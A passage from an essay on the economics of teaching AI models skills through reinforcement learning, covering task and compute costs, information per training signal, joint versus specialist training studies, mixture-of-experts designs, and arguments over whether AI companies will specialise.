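Training cost is a bigger obstacle for skills that are rarely used or change quickly than for common ones, because it is spread over fewer uses. A skill that cost $1 million to train comes to 10 cents a use over 10 million uses, but $100 a use over 10,000. A firm might pay $100 to prepare a company's annual tax return, but not to sort an invoice. If the law changes every year and the agent needs retraining, the cost of each year's training has to be spread over that year's returns alone.

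### What a new skill costs now

Developers now add many skills through RL, which needs tasks to practise, software to practise them in, and an automatic check on the result. In a webinar from the investment firm Norwest, Ali Ansari gave the example of improving a model's work on California tax returns for employees. A developer would define the situations the model can face and the actions it can take, then write practice tasks with a tax expert.

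Around the start of 2026, Barber and Denain asked 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers about this market for a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though a complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. A working copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost $300,000. One such copy may support hundreds of tasks.

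Practice adds the cost of computing. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume that a model makes 64 attempts at each task and produces 500,000 tokens per attempt, at $15 per million tokens:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480.

If the developer uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. Mechanize, the company behind the essay, sells such tasks and uses the estimate to argue that developers should pay more for them. The $15 is what customers paid for output from Grok 4, which is probably more than its developer spent on computing. The 500,000 tokens were a forecast for the following year. With the 100,000 that the company was already seeing, a run costs $96 per task.

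These figures give a rough estimate of what one skill costs to train. The coding model in Mehta's study improved after about one pass through 1,700 tasks. At $200 to $2,000 per task, plus $480 per task for practice, the total would be $1.2 million to $4.2 million, or 12 to 42 cents per use if the skill is used 10 million times. A skill that the model lacked entirely might take many more tasks.

Large developers can afford many skills at these prices. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in a year. That would buy 1,700 tasks for each of about 290 skills at the top of the price range, or about 2,900 skills at the bottom, not counting the cost of practice. Developers can also reuse what they buy. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of the $20,000 websites, and that such sites remain useful for training later models.

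A single model can practise many kinds of work. NVIDIA's *Mastering Agentic Techniques* reports that the company trained its Nemotron 3 Super model on 37 datasets with 21 automatic checkers. The model made about 1.2 million attempts, an average of about 32,000 per dataset.

### What a pass-or-fail score reveals

RL takes so much practice partly because a score contains very little information. If a model succeeds with probability p, finding out whether one attempt passed provides, on average,

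H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. At a 50% success rate, this is 1 bit. At 1% it is about 0.08 bits, because the model nearly always fails and one more failure is no surprise. A developer then needs about 12 attempts for each bit.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compares RL with pretraining in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Pretraining shows the model the correct next token at every step, which he estimates provides about 3 bits of information for most of the training. In RL, the model may produce 10,000 tokens, or a million on a long task, before it gets at most 1 bit. With a 1% success rate and 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model must generate about 124,000 tokens to get one bit, while pretraining on that much text could provide about 370,000 bits. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic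 Inefficiency* (2026) adds that RL also takes more computing time per token, because generating text takes much more than reading it.

Ord points out that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that giving partial credit can raise the limit for RL. Some bits are also more useful than others: a tax agent needs to know whether a tax return was correct more than it needs the exact wording of a comment on a website. A few bits can be enough if the model already has the ability and only needs to use it more often. In principle, picking the best of 1,000 known methods takes about 10 bits.

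A model's success rate before it trains on a skill therefore strongly affects how much that training costs. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has a 6% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. At 2%, the chance is 73%. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model could already pass at least 2% or 3% of the time. Broad pretraining can make later skills cheaper to train by raising the success rate to this level, even if it doesn't bring any of them up to the required standard.

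Ord expects RL to produce less breadth than pretraining did. Pretraining taught models about thousands of subjects without anyone choosing them, whereas developers pick the subjects for RL. He recalls that training DeepMind's agents by RL on one Atari game usually made it harder for them to learn another. But those agents had no broad pretraining, and language models have since improved on some unfamiliar tasks after RL on other tasks. His prediction is more convincing for facts, such as tax rates, than for methods of work.

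Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much better at learning from limited data. He gives more credit to wider and better training data. If he is right, developers achieved much of today's breadth by adding training data field by field. That would support the claim that every skill requires its own data, but this requirement hasn't kept the leading models narrow.

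### How far a budget stretches

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between teaching an agent more skills and improving the ones it has. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, November 2025) estimates from OpenAI's charts that raising a model's score on a mathematics competition from 20% to 80% took about 10,000 times as much RL computing, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase.

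Suppose two developers have the same RL budget. One spends it all on a single field, while the other divides it equally among 100. If practice in one field doesn't help in any other, the generalist gets a hundredth of the specialist's practice and scores 30 points lower in that field. A developer with 100 times the budget could match the specialist in every field. The gap would also shrink once the specialist had little left to gain from more practice.

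Increasing RL budgets will be harder than it was. Early increases in RL spending hardly affected the total cost of training, because RL started as a tiny share of it. Once a developer spends as much on RL as on pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL spending multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thinks this ends the period of cheap gains from RL.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that his evidence is thin because it consists of a few points on charts with some of the numbers removed, from models whose developer had little reason to economise on RL. It cites experiments in which a newer RL method improved more than twice as fast with added computing as an older one, though at a much smaller scale.

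The two also disagree about how long high running costs will last. By Ord's estimate, the same rise from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much computing per use. Unlike the cost of training, this cost can't be spread across more customers. If a difficult tax return takes $5 of computing, 10 million returns cost $50 million, far more than the $1 million spent on teaching the skill. Epoch AI answers that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. At that rate, the $5 return would cost 5 to 20 cents after two years. But Epoch AI warns that much of this decline comes from distilled models, which seem more brittle and may do better on benchmarks than in real work.

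### Training one network on several subjects

The most direct way to test whether sharing saves money is to train specialists and a generalist from the same base model. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, using two Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights. They used RL to train five specialists, one each in mathematics, science, coding, following instructions and office work with software tools. They then compared the specialists with three kinds of generalist: one trained on all five subjects together, one made by adding up the specialists' task vectors, and one distilled from the specialists.

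The table shows the average score on eight tests and the score on IFBench, a test of following instructions. For each test, the row for specialists uses the score of the specialist in that test's subject. Costs are relative to training all five specialists.

| | Total cost | Average, 4B | Average, 8B | IFBench, 4B | IFBench, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 57.0 | 42.0 | 30.3 | 25.9 |
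| Five specialists | 1 | 63.9 | 53.8 | 49.0 | 42.8 |
| Joint training | about 0.6 | 62.3 | 54.6 | 39.8 | 37.9 |
| Specialists, then merging | just over 1 | 63.7 | 53.7 | 41.0 | 37.0 |
| Specialists, then distillation | under 1.2 | 63.3 | 53.2 | 47.3 | 42.8 |

Joint training produced about the same average performance as separate training at 60% of the cost, a much smaller saving than the one assumed in the cost model. Part of the saving may come from using less data, since the five separate datasets had about 134,000 examples in total and the joint one had about 88,000.

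Specialists didn't always do best in their own fields. On one mathematics competition, the jointly trained 8-billion-weight model scored 47.2% and the mathematics specialist 39.9%. Training on mathematics, science or coding improved performance in the other two, and training on mathematics alone raised the science score by nearly as much as training on science did. Office work and instruction-following had little in common with the other subjects. Where subjects didn't help each other, progress in each depended on its share of the training. A developer can therefore expect related skills to need less training when taught together, but unrelated skills may each need as much as they would alone.

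Other experiments on small models are less favourable to joint training. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on four subjects and found that joint training fell clearly behind separate training in mathematics, chat and following instructions. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), a jointly trained model beat a mathematics specialist on 16 of 30 competition problems and did worse on 11. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance over 40% of the time, so the result is weak evidence either way.

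Learning subjects in sequence causes further losses. *CARE-RL* (2026) describes a model that gained 9.9 points in following instructions, then lost 1.9 of them while training on chat and mathematics. If every two further subjects removed a fifth of what remained, the model would keep about 11% of the original gain after twenty. Better training can reduce the loss. The paper's own method preserved more of the gain and produced a model that was better at mathematics than one trained only on mathematics. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found that RL in one subject can also make a later one harder to learn. One reason may be that mathematics training usually made the model's outputs less varied, which left fewer different attempts for later training to learn from.

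One network can evidently hold five subjects at close to specialist level, with some exceptions. These experiments don't show what happens with five hundred.

### Getting skills that already exist

A developer can often reuse its own specialists cheaply. In Wu's study, merging the finished specialists took minutes, and distillation added less than a fifth to the cost of training them. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combined a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist made from the same base model. Each specialist answered a few hundred problems, and the researchers used its layers' responses to calculate new weights for each layer of the combined model. This model kept most of both specialists' gains and averaged higher than either one across seven tests. Beating their averages is fairly easy, however, because each specialist had trained on only one of the two subjects.

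*REGEN* (2026) trains a generalist on the attempts that specialists made during their own RL. It reports results close to those of distillation from several teachers, while using much less compute.

Skills are harder to get from a company that keeps its weights private and forbids distillation. But rivals can often buy the same training material. Barber and Denain report that suppliers sell tasks and environments to several laboratories at once, and charge four to five times as much for exclusive use. A smaller firm can also start from an open-weight model, which saves it the 20,000 units for the foundation. So whether others' skills are expensive depends on the skill and the buyer.

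### Room inside the network

A network can run out of space, but written rules take up little of it. Suppose each weight can store 2 bits of usable knowledge, and a country's tax rules fill a million tokens with 3 bits of new information in each. The rules then need 3 million bits, or 1.5 million weights. An 8-billion-weight network could hold about 5,300 such sets of rules, and a trillion-weight network about 670,000, if they stored nothing else, though real networks need most of their space for other things. Interference between tasks is likely to cause trouble before the network runs out of space. The earlier two-weight network forgot task A even though it had room for both tasks.

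A larger network also costs more to run. An ordinary dense network uses every weight to process each token, so ten times the weights means about ten times the arithmetic, even for a simple invoice. Suppose the broad agent costs 50 cents a return and a small specialist distilled from it costs 10 cents. If training the specialist costs $400,000, the savings cover that cost after a million returns.

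A mixture-of-experts network avoids much of this arithmetic. It divides some of its layers into many blocks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. A model with a trillion weights might use only 40 billion for each token, and so do about as much arithmetic as a dense network with 40 billion weights. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model of this kind with 11 billion active weights. The router learns its own way of dividing the work and may choose different experts for the next token. The experts don't correspond to human professions such as accounting or law.

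A machine running a mixture-of-experts model still needs enough memory for the whole network. A large provider can spread the cost of that memory over thousands of people using the model at once, but a firm running one agent for itself can't. The design therefore makes a broadly skilled agent cheaper mainly for companies with many customers.

*Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) divides the skills among separate networks instead. The researchers sorted pretraining text by subject, trained one model on all of it for a while, then copied it for each subject and continued training the copies separately. When they split at the right time, this used data more efficiently than training a single model throughout. Splitting had an advantage in total size, since ten copies have ten times as many weights as one model, though each use needs only one copy.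 The result fits the third option in the cost model, in which a developer trains a shared foundation and then specialists.

### Why companies might specialise

Even if one network could hold every skill at a reasonable cost, companies might choose not to build it. Patel asked Sutskever why the first company with a human-like learner wouldn't keep all the gains. Sutskever answered that competition favours specialisation, in markets as in evolution. One company might become the best at one complicated kind of business, and another at litigation. Patel objected that a human-like learner could learn either job. Sutskever agreed, but said a company would by then have put so much computing into its field, and gained so much experience there, that others wouldn't want to start learning the same thing.

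His argument applies even when rivals have enough money and ability to enter a field. Suppose it costs $10 million to become excellent at tax litigation. Before that cost, a company with the field to itself would earn $30 million, but two companies would compete on price and earn $8 million each. The first company makes a profit of $20 million. A second would lose $2 million, so it stays out, even if it has a capable agent.

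Patel replied that companies would end up in different fields only if several of them got such a learner at about the same time. If one company got it first, it could set a copy to learn each job in the economy. In the example, that company would spend $10 million and earn $30 million in each field, so investors would have good reason to lend it the money. Sutskever accepted the logic, but his intuition was still that companies would specialise.

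He didn't explain the intuition, but Barber and Denain's interviews suggest one reason for it. Their interviewees said the main difficulty in producing more training tasks was managing the experts who write them and maintaining quality. Copying an agent doesn't give a company a good manager of tax experts, or a law firm willing to let the agent learn from its cases. If a new field requires these, a company that leads in another field may have little advantage there.

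However, Sutskever himself said that when one AI company makes an advance, the others have so far scrambled to produce something similar, and prices have fallen. Rivals have therefore repeated each other's investments, and distillation and shared training environments make this easier. If imitation reduced the second company's cost to $5 million, the company would make a $3 million profit, so it would enter the market. Cheap imitation therefore weakens both Sutskever's case for specialisation and Patel's case for one company taking everything.

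### Drexler's services

Drexler had other reasons to expect specialisation. In 2019 he argued that AI would develop as a collection of services, each with a limited task, and that some of these services would develop new ones. Together they could do whatever a single general agent could, without any one of them needing general ability, and people could understand and control them more easily.

In 2023 he revised part of this, writing that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but that language models had shown one general technology could translate, program and answer medical questions. He thought his broader account still fitted, because developers adapt general models to particular roles through prompts and further training. He admitted that language models weakened his argument that a single general system would be too complicated, though he didn't think they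 refuted it.

One objection to dividing a job among services is that each handover can introduce errors, which compound like errors over the steps of a long job. A service may also fail to pass on something important, as when GPT-6 Astra had its notes but not its hidden reasoning. And if a client's question involves tax, employment law and a document in another language, whatever divides it among the services has to know something about all three, so it starts to resemble the general agent that the services were supposed to replace.

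Drexler's revised position is also harder to test. If one network counts as several services whenever people use it for several tasks, almost any successful general model fits his account. The remaining difference is in how people organise the work. A tax firm can give an agent access only to the accounts it needs and check the figures before another agent files them. These controls may be worth having even if they slow the work. The firm can use them with one set of weights or several, so training cost doesn't determine whether it should adopt them.

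### What companies sell

AI companies now sell both general and specialised models, and they often make one kind from the other. Step 3.5 Flash's developers used RL to train specialists in mathematics, coding, tool use and other areas, then distilled them into one general model. As with DeepSeek-V4, the cost of developing the general model included training the specialists.

Other companies start with a general model and specialise it. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* describes how Cursor optimised its Composer model for its own programming software. It argues that more companies should train models on their work, so that learning accumulates in the models' weights. NVIDIA recommends adapting open models to jobs such as customer support and security, but advises trying cheaper methods first where they suit the problem. For example, if a model lacks facts about a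 field, NVIDIA suggests giving it documents to consult.

Both have reasons to favour this approach, since Sequoia invests in technology companies and NVIDIA sells the chips that training requires. Neither compares a specialised model with a leading general one on the same work at the same cost. Composer shows that one company found specialising worthwhile, but a programming assistant's training cost is spread over a very large number of uses.

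The tax firm could use a general model with a skill file in countries where it submits 50 returns a year, and a small specialist model in countries where it submits a million.
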